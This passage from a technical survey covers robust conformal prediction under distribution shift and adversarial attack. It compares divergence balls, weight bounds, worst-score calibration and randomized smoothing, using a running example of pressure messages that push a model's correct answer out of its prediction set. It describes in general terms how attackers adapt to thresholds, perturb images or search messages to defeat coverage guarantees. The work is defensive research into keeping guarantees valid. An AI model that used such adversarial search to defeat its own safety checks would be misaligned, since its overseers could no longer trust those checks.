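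*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how far data points must move to turn the calibration distribution into the test distribution. A test distribution is allowed if its points can be paired with those of the calibration distribution so that at most a share ρ of the pairs are more than ε apart. The local parameter ε limits how far ordinary points can move, and the global parameter ρ limits the share of points that can move farther.

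An adversary can reach every distribution in the set in two steps. They first shift each point by up to ε, then move a fraction ρ of the points anywhere, including places with no calibration data. For photographs, the first step might add slight noise to every image, and the second might replace or mislabel a few images. The set is a total variation ball when ε = 0, and each point can move by at most ε when ρ = 0.

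The set keeps its form when the defender converts the data to scores, provided the score can't change too abruptly. If moving a data point by a distance d changes its score by at most kd, where k is called a Lipschitz constant, then the distribution of scores lies in a set with local parameter kε and the same global parameter ρ.

When the set is drawn directly around scores, with ε in score units, the worst-case threshold is simple:

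threshold = (1 − α + ρ)-quantile of the calibration scores + ε.

This is because a calibration score of at most t − ε is still at most t after a local movement. The threshold t therefore still covers it unless it is among the share ρ that the adversary can place anywhere, so coverage is at least F₀(t − ε) − ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues also construct distributions that come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no smaller threshold guarantees coverage of 1 − α. With uniform clean scores, α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.03, the threshold is 0.93 + 0.02 = 0.95. As with total variation, ρ must stay below α.

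This set doesn't give a useful threshold for the running example on its original scale. Coverage at t = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.25 under pressure, and the bound allows a drop that large only if ε + ρ is at least 0.25. Any such set containing the all-pressured distribution therefore requires a threshold of at least 1.15, which exceeds the highest possible score.

The answer is very different on another scale. If the defender replaces each score s with −ln(−ln s), the order of the scores stays the same, but pressure now adds exactly ln 2, or about 0.69, to every score. Setting ε to ln 2 and ρ to zero then gives a threshold equivalent to 0.949 on the original scale, which is exactly the correct threshold for the pressured contexts. But the defender has to know how the pressure acts to find that scale. Rescaling doesn't affect KL divergence or total variation, because they depend only on likelihood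 ratios.

### Results on shifted data

Cauchois and colleagues first tested the idea on nine public regression data sets. They split each one randomly into thirds for training a random forest, calibrating to a 95% coverage target, and testing, and repeated this over 50 splits. They created a covariate shift by reweighting test inputs along the direction in which inputs varied most. Ordinary calibration often missed the target, sometimes by a wide margin, even when the shift was small.

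They then used a χ² ball with a radius of 0.01, roughly the median divergence across all the data sets and strengths of shift. On five of the nine data sets, average coverage was consistently above 95%, which ordinary calibration had not achieved on any of them. But the divergences they report for these five are all larger than the radius. Four are between 0.02 and 0.05, and the fifth, for airfoil noise, is 3.65. The guarantee didn't apply to shifts that large, so the high coverage there shows that many distributions outside a ball are less harmful than the worst one inside it. The same is true in the running example, where a KL radius of 0.019, a tenth of the actual distance, would give the required threshold of 0.949.

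In a more realistic test, Cauchois and colleagues calibrated on the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images and tested on newer ones, over 20 random splits. Other researchers had collected the newer images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary calibration covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images when the target was 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images when the target was 90%. The χ² method covered more with each of three ways of setting the radius, and Cauchois and colleagues describe its prediction sets as not substantially larger.

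Aolaritei and colleagues compared their method with ordinary calibration and the χ² method, using a 90% coverage target. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added random noise to the test images and changed between 1% and 5% of the labels. Over 30 splits, ordinary calibration lost more coverage as the changes grew, while both robust methods stayed valid. The robust methods produced prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the new method's sets were significantly smaller on MNIST.

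The comparison does not clearly favour either method. Aolaritei and colleagues knew exactly what noise and label errors they had introduced, and their method's parameters correspond directly to these. They tuned the χ² radius by hand for each setting because it has no such correspondence. Coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they could not be sure they had found the smallest adequate value.

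They also used wildlife photographs from new camera positions, as Wang and Goel did, and measured coverage for many combinations of ε between 0 and 2 and ρ between 0 and 0.02. The combinations that gave 90% coverage produced sets of about seven of the 182 classes, which is a useful reduction. But picking those combinations requires the test labels, so the experiment shows that good parameters exist, but not that a defender could have found them beforehand.

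### Choosing the radius

An obvious objection is that the radius is arbitrary. The guarantee depends on it, but a defender who could not predict the shift may be no better at predicting how large its KL divergence will be. Zhao and colleagues treat the radius as a parameter chosen in advance. Rahaman and colleagues say that it is impossible to know without prior knowledge, but that it could be tuned to add a safety margin.

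Coverage declines gradually as the true distance exceeds the radius, so a moderate error in the radius does limited damage. If the defender in the example sets the KL radius to 0.05 instead of 0.193, the threshold is 0.969. The guarantee for distributions at the true distance falls from 90% to about 81%, although actual coverage on pressured contexts would be 94%.

Cauchois and colleagues propose to learn the radius from variation within the calibration data. They reason that future data may differ from the average of past data at least as much as parts of the past data already do. Prediction sets that cover each group in a population will also cover any new mixture of those groups. The procedure looks for badly covered regions.

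1. Pick a random direction in the space of inputs. Consider every slab across it, meaning all inputs between two parallel planes, that contains at least a share δ of the calibration inputs.
2. Find the threshold that gives coverage of 1 − α in the worst of these slabs.
3. Repeat for many directions, and take a threshold high enough for most of them, such as 95%.
4. Find the radius whose worst-case quantile equals that threshold.

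In one simulation, Cauchois and colleagues used 5,000 directions and a δ of one third. A faster version uses linear regression on half of the calibration data to predict the scores from the inputs, then searches only along the direction in which the predicted scores rise. They prove that this version finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, and recommend it as a heuristic otherwise.

The procedure finds the threshold first, then computes the radius from it. Suppose 20% of the calibration contexts in the example were pressured and the search could isolate them. It would choose a threshold of 0.949, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.011. The all-pressured distribution is 0.13 from that calibration mixture, far outside the ball, but coverage on it would still be 90%.

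The defender still has to choose δ and the shape of the regions. If δ were one third, the worst region in the example would contain three pressured contexts for every two clean ones. The threshold would be 0.936, and coverage would drop to 87.6% if every context became pressured. If the calibration data contained no pressured contexts, the search would find no pressured region to protect against.

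Aolaritei and colleagues set ρ to the share of labels they had changed. In theory, ε should be the noise size times the Lipschitz constant of the score, but estimates of that constant gave very loose bounds, so they multiplied by 2 instead because that was enough in practice. The theorem doesn't justify that choice, so their coverage results are partly empirical. They leave automatic estimation of both parameters to future work.

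Rahaman and colleagues estimate the radius from a few observations of the new environment. They study a simulated vehicle that must avoid two moving obstacles. A generative model produces calibration scores for current conditions, such as the obstacles' sideways speed. This brings the calibration distribution closer to the test distribution, so the radius only has to cover the remaining gap. When they have no data for the current conditions, they pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. Across ten shifted environments with a 90% coverage target, the robust versions maintained coverage and almost always avoided collisions. The version without a radius used the same generated scores but had collisions when the vehicle planned its whole route in advance.

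### Justifying a radius against an adversary

Past shifts are reasonable evidence of how large future natural shifts will be. New camera positions next year will probably differ from this year's about as much as this year's differed from last year's, since camera placement doesn't depend on the threshold. But an attacker may adapt to the threshold. If mild pressure no longer removes correct answers from the prediction set, they can write more persuasive messages, and the record of earlier attacks shows only how much persuasion was needed before. Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work even the non-malicious version of this problem, in which other road users react to the vehicle's plans.

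The experiments above can't show whether worst-case coverage holds against an adversary, because their shifts came from nature, random noise or the experimenters' own settings. A defender needs a reason to believe that the adversary can't choose a distribution outside the allowed set, and a limit on what the adversary controls can provide one.

For total variation, the relevant limit is the share of test cases the attacker can affect. If a platform knows that at most 3% of its incoming messages can come from unverified accounts, and the rest are unaffected, the total variation distance is at most 0.03 whatever those accounts send. The defender calibrates at 93% instead of 90%, and the guarantee holds even if the attackers change tactics every day. This approach fails once they control a share of α or more. Hu and Su's attacker could affect every test case unless restricted further. A defender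 would then need a bound on how much each score can change, which can sometimes be derived from bounds on changes to individual inputs.

A limit on how many cases an attacker can choose from can justify a KL radius. Suppose an attacker can't alter cases but can draw m clean ones and submit the one with the highest score. The share of submitted scores up to t is then tᵐ, and the KL divergence from clean scores is ln m − 1 + 1/m. With m = 2, this is the pressured distribution of the running example, and the divergence is 0.193. A defender who limits each user to two attempts could therefore justify a radius of 0.193 without any record of past attacks.

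However, the KL ball is an inefficient way to use this knowledge. With five attempts, the radius is 0.81, and the defender would need about 85,000 calibration examples to get a finite threshold, even though a threshold of 0.979 is enough to cover 90% of the submitted cases. The attacker's selection can make a case at most m times as common, and bounding the weights directly would use that limit far better than bounding their average divergence.

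## Combining weights with a worst case

A limit of two attempts per user ensures that no case becomes more than twice as common, but it doesn't determine the exact weights that reweighting needs. A defender can still use the limit by setting a lower and an upper bound on each weight. If the two bounds coincide, this is ordinary reweighting, and the further apart they are, the more the defender relies on planning for the worst case. On this view, the two approaches differ only in degree, and a defender should estimate whatever the data can identify and plan for the worst case in whatever they can't.

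### Limits on the weights

Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, define the allowed set by

ℓ(x) ≤ w(x, y) ≤ u(x),

where w(x, y) is the likelihood ratio of an input and its answer together. The weight may depend on the answer, so the set includes changes in the relation between input and answer as well as covariate shift.

The worst distribution in the set puts the largest weights on the highest scores. Writing S for the score of the true answer, the worst-case coverage of a threshold t is the larger of

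E[ℓ(X) · 1{S ≤ t}] and 1 − E[u(X) · 1{S > t}],

with both averages taken over the calibration distribution. The first expression gives every score up to t its smallest possible weight, and the second gives every score above t its largest.

For the user with two attempts, the ratio limits are ℓ = 0 and u = 2. Clean scores are uniform in the running example, so a share 1 − t of them lies above a threshold t, and miscoverage is at most 2(1 − t). Setting this bound to 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.95, close to the exact 0.949 and well below the KL ball's 0.994. With five attempts, the ratio limit gives 0.98, compared with an exact value of 0.979. The defender then needs 49 calibration examples for a finite threshold, compared with about 85,000 for the KL ball.

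This is the earlier rule of dividing α by the largest ratio, and it is exact for a defender who knows only that maximum. It also works against an adaptive adversary, because a threshold that misses a share m of clean cases misses at most a share 2m of the submitted ones, no matter when the adversary chooses them. Calibrating at an error level of α/2 keeps the average of m at or below α/2.

Jin and colleagues' main algorithm is stricter because it normalises the weights and so doesn't use the fact that true weights average 1. With limits of ½ and 2, it gives a population-level threshold of 0.973, and with a lower limit of 0 it always returns a vacuous set. Their second algorithm uses that fact and reaches 0.95 with unlimited data, but it adds a safety margin so that coverage holds for, say, 95% of calibration samples. With 1,000 examples and their simplest margin, the threshold is about 0.993,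 though they use a tighter margin in their experiments.

### Where the limits come from

Jin and colleagues developed the method for medical and social data. Suppose a hospital gave a drug only to patients in critical condition and didn't record their condition. An analyst wants to predict how an untreated patient would have done with the drug, but can calibrate only on treated patients. The analyst can estimate a weight v(x) to account for differences between the two groups in recorded characteristics such as age, but not for differences due to the unrecorded condition. The analyst therefore assumes that knowing the condition would change a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ, which means the true weight lies between v(x)/Γ and Γv(x). When Γ is 1, the method is ordinary reweighting.

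Γ can't be estimated from the data, so Jin and colleagues compute, for each person, the smallest Γ at which the evidence of a benefit disappears. In data on a programme to change students' attitudes to learning, this value was above 2 for 7.2% of students at the 90% level. A defender could report robustness in the same way, by stating how much more common the worst cases would have to become before coverage fell below the target.

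In simulations with Γ up to 5 and hidden factors designed to be nearly as harmful as the assumption allows, average coverage over 1,000 runs stayed above every target tried. Ignoring the hidden factor led to coverage below the target. Errors in the estimated limits lowered coverage only slightly, because an error reduces coverage only if it puts a limit on the wrong side of the true weight. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) also allows for uncertainty in estimated weights, but it assumes that only the inputs shift and requires unlabelled inputs from the test distribution.

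### Splitting the shift in two

A limit on every weight is too demanding if a hidden factor usually has little influence but occasionally has a great deal. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, limit the average instead. They allow any covariate shift, as long as the defender can estimate it from unlabelled test inputs, and assume that for each input x the new distribution of answers stays within an f-divergence ρ of the old one. Their guarantee is

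min over all Q with D(Q(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|x)) ≤ ρ for every x of P(the set contains Y) ≥ 1 − α,

where every Q has the same, estimated distribution of inputs.

The method computes the usual weighted threshold at the stricter level β* from the f-divergence ball instead of at 1 − α. The weights give coverage of β* on the new inputs if the relation between input and answer is unchanged. If that relation changes within the radius ρ, coverage for any single input can fall from β to g(β) at worst. Because g is convex, the same bound holds after averaging over inputs, so coverage is at least g(β*) = 1 − α. The method reduces to reweighting when ρ = 0 and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the weights are equal.

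The argument also holds if ρ limits how much the distribution of scores for a given question can change. Hu and Su's attacker alters this distribution.

Ai and Ren first tested the method on simulated data with 50 input variables and a 90% target. The test inputs had a different mean, and large errors were 1.59 times as common as in calibration, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.01. Over 100 runs, ordinary and weighted calibration fell short of 90%. Using a single KL ball around inputs and answers together often gave infinitely long intervals. The split method came very close to 90% at the correct radius and stayed reasonably close at larger radii.

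They then used three real data sets with an 80% target and 100 random splits of each:

- partly synthetic outcomes for 10,391 students, with two variables hidden from the model
- census records, calibrating on New York to predict in South Dakota whether a person earns more than $50,000
- a study of people's willingness to share headlines about COVID, calibrating on the original participants and testing on those in a replication.

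Each time, weighting alone gave coverage below the 80% target, the single ball gave coverage far above it, and the split method stayed near it over a wide range of radii.

The single ball was at a disadvantage, however, because Ai and Ren set its radius to ρ plus the estimated divergence between the two input distributions. A ball around scores might have needed a much smaller radius. In the running example, suppose again that the share of pressured contexts rises from 5% to 20% and that more persuasive messages change the distribution function of pressured scores from t² to t³. The KL divergence within pressured contexts is ln 1.5 − ⅓, or about 0.072. No pressured score becomes more than 1.5 times as common, so a defender who also knows that clean contexts are unaffected can bound miscoverage by 0.8(1 − t) + 0.2 × 1.5(1 − t²).

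| Rule | Threshold | Coverage after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.915 | 88.6% |
| Exact threshold for the attacked data | 0.926 | 90.0% |
| Weights and a ratio limit of 1.5 in pressured contexts | 0.927 | 90.2% |
| KL ball around scores, radius 0.011 | 0.941 | 92.0% |
| Weights and a KL radius of 0.072 for every input | 0.981 | 97.3% |
| KL ball around inputs and scores together, radius 0.154 | 0.991 | 98.8% |

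Splitting the shift improves on a single ball around all the data, but not on a single ball around the scores. The split method applies the same radius to every input, so it also protects clean contexts that the attacker can't alter. The ball around the scores is smaller because its radius measures the combined effect of both changes, but the defender would have to know that effect in advance. When ρ is unknown, Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a few labelled test cases or reporting results for a range of values.

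### Several source distributions

A defender with labelled data from several places or kinds of attack can guard against all of them at once without a radius. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, consider K sources with distributions P₁, …, P_K and require

min over k of P_k(the set contains Y) ≥ 1 − α.

The defender calibrates on each source separately and keeps every answer that appears in at least one of the resulting prediction sets. Coverage on a mixture is the weighted average of the coverages on its parts, so the guarantee for each source extends to every mixture of them. If all sources use the same score, this method is equivalent to using the highest threshold, which is 0.949 when the sources are clean and pressured contexts.

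The merged sets can be large, especially if the most likely answer differs between sources. Yang and Jin show that the smallest sets with the required coverage for each input come from a shared score, a weighted sum of an answer's probabilities under each source. At each input, only sources that are hard to cover there get a positive weight. Yang and Jin estimate these weights on training data and then calibrate as before, so errors in the estimates make the sets larger but don't reduce coverage.

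In simulations with three sources and a 90% coverage target, the method made prediction sets 34% smaller than simple merging in one classification setting and 22% smaller in a regression setting. It also kept worst-case coverage near 90% on satellite images from six groups of regions, on wealth estimates for urban and rural areas, and on medical records. Calibrating on only urban or only rural areas gave coverage as low as about 60% on the other type of area.

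The adversary may choose a source for every test case and keep the choice secret. Choosing after seeing the thresholds helps the adversary a little, because it can pick a source whose calibration sample happened to give a low threshold. If six sources were equally hard and each source's coverage depended only on its own threshold, this would lower coverage by about 1.2 percentage points on average with 999 calibration examples per source.

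The guarantee assumes that the adversary doesn't choose among the cases drawn from a source. If the adversary draws two pressured cases and submits the one with the higher score, coverage at a threshold of 0.949 falls to 81%, because hand-picked cases aren't a mixture of the sources. The guarantee also doesn't cover new messages that none of the sources contain.

### A class of reweightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, protect against a whole class of covariate shifts. The defender chooses features Φ(x), such as indicators of groups, and the class F contains every weighted sum of them. For a non-negative f in F, let P_f be the setting in which each input x becomes more or less common in proportion to f(x), while the relation between input and answer stays the same. The guarantee is

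P_f(the set contains Y) ≥ 1 − α for every non-negative f in F,

leaving out functions that are zero on all calibration inputs. The threshold is now a function g(x) in the same class F. For each candidate answer y, the defender proceeds as follows.

1. Add the test input to the calibration data, with s(x, y) as its score.
2. Fit g by minimising a loss of (1 − α)(S − g) when a score S is above its threshold g and α(g − S) when it is below. With α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.
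3. Keep y if s(x, y) ≤ g(x).

If g minimises the total loss, adding a small multiple of any f in F can't reduce it further. Setting the derivative to zero gives, apart from scores exactly equal to their thresholds,

Σ f(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0.

So the weighted coverage of the n + 1 examples is 1 − α for every f in the class at once. When y is the true answer, the test example is exchangeable with the others, and the guarantee follows.

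In the running example, indicators for clean and pressured contexts give thresholds of 0.90 and 0.949 respectively, which keep coverage at 90% whatever the share of pressured contexts. This avoids the excess coverage that Yang and Jin's single threshold gives on clean contexts, but the defender must be able to tell the two kinds of context apart at test time. If an attacker can make pressured contexts look clean, the defender applies the lower threshold to them, and coverage on those contexts falls to 81%.

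A larger class requires more data. With 1,000 calibration examples, two groups and continuous scores, coverage for a group that makes up 5% of the data may exceed the target by up to four percentage points. If there are more features than examples, g can fit every score exactly and the prediction sets become uninformative. No method can give informative sets with exact coverage for every possible f, so for very rich classes Gibbs and colleagues penalize complicated thresholds and estimate the resulting coverage under each shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that choosing the class requires precise knowledge of the shifts to expect, and that the sets can become too large to be useful.

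The guarantee averages over calibration samples for a fixed f, so it doesn't directly cover an adversary who picks f after seeing the thresholds. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, prove a version that does. They also let the weight depend on the answer, which brings in some changes to the relation between input and answer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, every weight function w in a class with d features satisfies

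|E[w(X, Y) · (1{Y in the set} − (1 − α))]| ≤ max|w| · (C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)).

The bound holds for all weights simultaneously, so the adversary may choose the weights last. It shrinks at the best possible rate, but the constant C is unspecified and the bound is loose for small samples. With 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and weights up to 4, the last term alone adds 34 percentage points to the bound.

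### What the adversary must leave fixed

Ai and Ren's guarantee still holds if the adversary chooses the change of relation after seeing the thresholds, because their bound on that change applies to each input and each calibration sample separately. But the distribution of inputs has to stay as the defender estimated it. If it doesn't, the coverage guarantee falls by half the average error in the weights, multiplied by the slope of g at β*. That slope is about 2.2 in the example, so the stricter level more than doubles the loss from wrong weights. If the defender weights for a 20% share of pressured contexts and the attacker then pressures every context, the formula allows a loss of more than 100 percentage points, which leaves no guarantee. Actual coverage would still be 94%, but only because the threshold of 0.981 was so conservative.

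The more precise rule, with weights and a ratio limit of 1.5, has no such reserve. At its threshold of 0.927, the same move reduces coverage to 80%. A defender who doesn't trust the mix to stay the same can keep the ratio limit and guard against every possible share of pressured contexts. Miscoverage is then at most 1.5(1 − t²), which gives a threshold of 0.966. If the share is still 20%, coverage is 95% rather than 90% because the threshold doesn't rely on an estimate of the share.

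The mix has to hold for longer when it is harder to estimate. Estimating a share of 20% with a standard error of four points takes only about 100 unlabelled contexts, and an error of that size changes coverage by about half a point. In the census experiment, Ai and Ren used about 1,000 unlabelled 76-dimensional inputs for each estimate.

The defender can sometimes make the adversary choose all the test inputs before seeing any predictions. Ai and Ren's algorithm receives the test inputs as a batch, splits them at random and uses each half to estimate the weights for the other. If users must submit the whole batch first, an attacker can't change the inputs in response to the weights or make one half systematically milder than the other. This works for a monthly batch of insurance claims, but not for a chat system that has to answer each message as it arrives. The chat system must always estimate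 the weights from earlier messages, so an attacker can send mild messages while the defender collects data and harsher ones afterwards.

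## Prediction sets that hold for every move open to the attacker

If the defender can compute each calibration question's worst score under any permitted message, they can set the threshold from those scores without predicting which messages will arrive. An attacker then gains nothing by sending mild messages during data collection and harsh ones later, because the threshold already allows for the harshest message they could send. The guarantee holds even if the attacker reads the question, knows the threshold and picks a message for that question alone.

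### Where "for every" stands

Let 𝒜 be the list of moves open to the attacker, and write a(x) for the input x after move a. The worst-case guarantees for sets of distributions have the form

for every Q in 𝒬: P(the set contains Y) ≥ 1 − α.

The stronger guarantee moves "for every" inside the probability:

P(for every a in 𝒜, the set for a(X) contains Y) ≥ 1 − α.

The stronger guarantee implies the weaker one for any distribution that the moves open to the attacker can produce. Suppose the attacker picks moves by a rule that may depend on the question, the true answer, the threshold and coin flips. Whenever the set contains the true answer under every move, it also does so under the move the rule picks. Coverage under the rule is therefore at least 1 − α.

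The converse can fail. Suppose one message applies the running example's pressure only to science questions and another only to history questions. Half the questions are science and half are history, and clean scores are uniform in both subjects. If the attacker sends the same message with every question, coverage at a threshold t is ½t + ½t², which is 90% at t = 0.932 for either message. If the attacker instead reads each question and sends the message for its subject, every question is pressured, and coverage at the same threshold falls to 0.932², or 87%.

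This gap disappears if 𝒬 also includes the distributions that question-by-question rules produce, because one of those rules always sends the message that gives the true answer the highest score. That message is the most harmful one whatever the threshold is. Knowing the threshold can save the attacker effort, but it can't reduce coverage further than always maximising the score does.

### Calibrating on the worst score

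Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, prove the stronger guarantee for a simple change to ordinary calibration.

1. For each calibration example, compute the highest score that any move can give the true answer, Mᵢ = max over a in 𝒜 of s(a(Xᵢ), Yᵢ).
2. Take the k-th smallest of M₁, …, Mₙ as the threshold, with the same k as in ordinary calibration.
3. At test time, score the input as it arrives and keep every answer whose score is within the threshold.

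The rank argument applies to the maxima. If the examples are exchangeable before any attack, so are M₁, …, Mₙ₊₁, and Mₙ₊₁ is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. The score the defender sees for the true answer can't exceed Mₙ₊₁.

In the running example, the attacker can either leave the question alone or apply pressure, which turns a clean score s into √s. The larger of the two scores is √s, so the threshold is √0.9, or 0.949, the same as for the all-pressured distribution. The example with science and history questions has the same maxima, so its threshold is also 0.949.

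Csillag and colleagues also bound coverage for a single calibration set. If the data are independent, coverage under all moves at once is at least 1 − α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for a share 1 − δ of calibration sets of n examples. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 3.9 percentage points.

The guarantee still requires that the attacker not choose which questions the system receives. The attacker can choose which of the arriving questions to attack, as long as leaving a question unchanged is one of the listed moves, but submitting only questions with high maxima breaks exchangeability.

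### Bounding the maximum by smoothing

For a photograph, the list might contain every change whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, is at most r. Nobody can try them all, and a search that finds harmful changes may still miss worse ones and leave the threshold too low. The defender therefore needs an upper bound on the maximum.

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, get one from randomised smoothing. They average an answer's score over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise v of standard deviation σ added. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so the two averages can't differ much, whatever the model does. For scores between 0 and 1, the smoothed score

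Φ⁻¹(E[s(x + v, y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, rises by at most r/σ under any allowed change. The defender calibrates on clean smoothed scores and adds r/σ to the threshold. With r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, for example, an average score of 0.50 can rise to at most Φ(0.5), or 0.69.

On CIFAR-10 with a 90% target, attacks reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets to about 30%. Gendler and colleagues restored the target with slightly larger sets. But their theorem assumes the exact average over the noise, which a computer can only estimate from a finite number of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) corrected the guarantee. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often produces trivial sets. That paper instead uses neural-network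 verifiers, programs that bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, keep the smoothing but use more information about the noisy scores. If the defender knows only that the scores average 0.50, half of them could be 0 and half could be 1, in which case a small change could raise the average to 0.69. If every noisy copy scores about 0.50, the average must stay near 0.50 after a small change. Their bound distinguishes these cases because it uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. They also show that the defender can bound just the true answer's score on each calibration example, as in the three steps above, instead of the score of every possible answer for every test input.

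After correction for sampling error, the older method's sets on CIFAR-10 grew to almost all ten classes at large radii, while the new ones stayed small on average. The new sets still grow quickly with the radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran an experiment with poisoned calibration data in which they allowed for a change to every calibration example, which leads to the same calculation as an attack at test time. The average set grew from 2.5 labels at a radius of 0.12 to 4.5 at 0.25, or from 3.2 to 7.3 after correction for sampling error. These radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.25 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each of its 3,072 values by about one brightness step out of 255.

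A defender could convert such a radius into an f-divergence ball around the score distribution, but Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the resulting sets can be needlessly conservative.

Smoothing also takes many model calls, typically about 2,000 to certify one prediction, according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) by Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski. They replace the full check with a faster one, calibrated so that on average at most a share α of inputs both pass the check and have their prediction changed by the attack. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14 and α = 0.05, the faster check approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full check. It used one model call instead of 1,950, and both methods used another 50 to choose the label. The attacker knows the model and the clean input but moves before the defender draws the noise, so the noise must be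 unpredictable, though everything else can be public.

### Most moves instead of every move

Prediction sets that allow for the worst change are often larger than typical changes require. Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, therefore ask for coverage of 1 − α when the change is random and independent of the example. For each calibration example, their method draws random changes and takes a high quantile of the resulting scores. It then sets the threshold at a high quantile of these values across examples. With α = 0.1, the defender could protect 95% of examples against 94.7% of changes each, because 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90.

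On CIFAR-100, the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues had coverage far above the target and produced large sets, while the relaxed method came closer to the target with smaller sets. The relaxed method is a sensible choice for camera noise, but its guarantee can be worthless against an attacker. If one message in twenty removes the right answer from the set, an attacker who can find that message will send it every time. In principle, every question could have such a message, and coverage against this attacker would then be zero even though 95% of random messages do no harm.

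### People who change their own features

The same construction applies when people change the inputs to get a better decision. Csillag and colleagues consider students who want to keep "dropout" out of their prediction set and spammers who want to keep "spam" out of theirs. Neither group can change the true outcome.

One way to list the moves is to assume that a person with features x switches to the x′ that maximises

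u(x′) − c(x, x′)/λ,

where u is the benefit, c is the cost of the change and λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, people make only free changes, and at λ = 1 they weigh the full benefit against the actual cost. The benefit can be the score of the outcome they want to exclude. Another way is to let simulated people try several small random changes, keep the best one and repeat. If the best change depends on the threshold, the defender can list the best responses to every possible threshold.

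Csillag and colleagues set a 90% target and measured how often the prediction set contained the true answer under all the listed changes at once. The table gives results for the cost-based list. The retrained model had learned from data that already included people's responses.

| Data | Model | Ordinary calibration | Worst-score calibration | Labels added per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
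| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

The extra coverage requires much larger prediction sets when the model is easy to fool. An email has only two possible labels, so an average increase of more than one label means that some sets went from containing neither label to containing both, which is uninformative. Retraining removed most of that increase.

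The defender in these tests knew the list of changes. Csillag and colleagues also prove that if people make an unlisted change, coverage falls by no more than the average total variation distance between that change and the closest listed one. The bound helps only if changes are partly random. If two deterministic changes always lead to different features, even slightly different ones, their distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound guarantees nothing. When simulated students made more rounds of changes than the defender had prepared for, coverage generally fell below the target, unless the defender had already allowed for many rounds. In the running example, a defender who prepares for pressure that turns t into t² gets 85% coverage if a more persuasive message turns it into t³.

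### Calibrating on attacked data

An approach that needs less computation is to run one known attack on the calibration data and calibrate on the resulting scores. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines how far the real attack's strength can differ from the strength used in calibration. The attack it uses moves pixel values in a single step, by a fixed amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error.

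Their theory, an approximation for weak attacks, predicts that coverage stays within a chosen tolerance of the target over an interval of attack strengths at test time. A stronger attack during calibration shifts this interval upwards without widening it. The interval is narrower if the model reacts strongly to small changes or if many scores lie near the threshold.

For a vision transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and calibrated at an attack strength of 8/255, coverage fell steadily from 93.0% at a test strength of 2/255 to 85.2% at 14/255. It stayed within two percentage points of the 90% target from 4/255 to 10/255. The prediction sets contained about eight of the ten classes, so they were not very informative. Training on attacked images made them much smaller.

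But training on attacked images could also reverse the pattern, so that a weaker attack did more damage. A model trained at 12/255 and calibrated at 8/255 had sets of little more than one class, and its coverage was 90.0% at a test strength of 8/255 but only 70.7% at 2/255. Perhaps the model had learned to classify images altered by the strong attack but not slightly altered ones. This couldn't happen with the true maximum over all changes up to 8/255, since those include every change up to 2/255. Calibrating on one attack protects against similar attacks, but strength alone is a poor measure of how similar two attacks are.

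Qian and Xing also report that the smoothing method of Gendler and colleagues failed to maintain coverage in preliminary trials on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. This need not contradict the theorem, which covers only changes of limited Euclidean length. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7, many times the radii of 0.12 and 0.25 above.

### Listing the moves in free text

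A guarantee against the attacker's worst move depends on a complete list of the moves open to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues (2019) show in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that Gaussian noise protects against exactly the changes within a Euclidean ball, if the defender knows nothing else about the model. An attacker who writes messages isn't restricted to such a ball. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while sharing hardly any words with the original.

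A list of attacker moves that includes all possible text is complete but too long to search. A message of 200 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁹⁴⁰ forms. Even if the defender could search them all, the prediction sets might be useless. If some message can drive the probability of the true answer to zero on more than a share α of questions, the threshold reaches its highest possible value and every set contains all possible answers.

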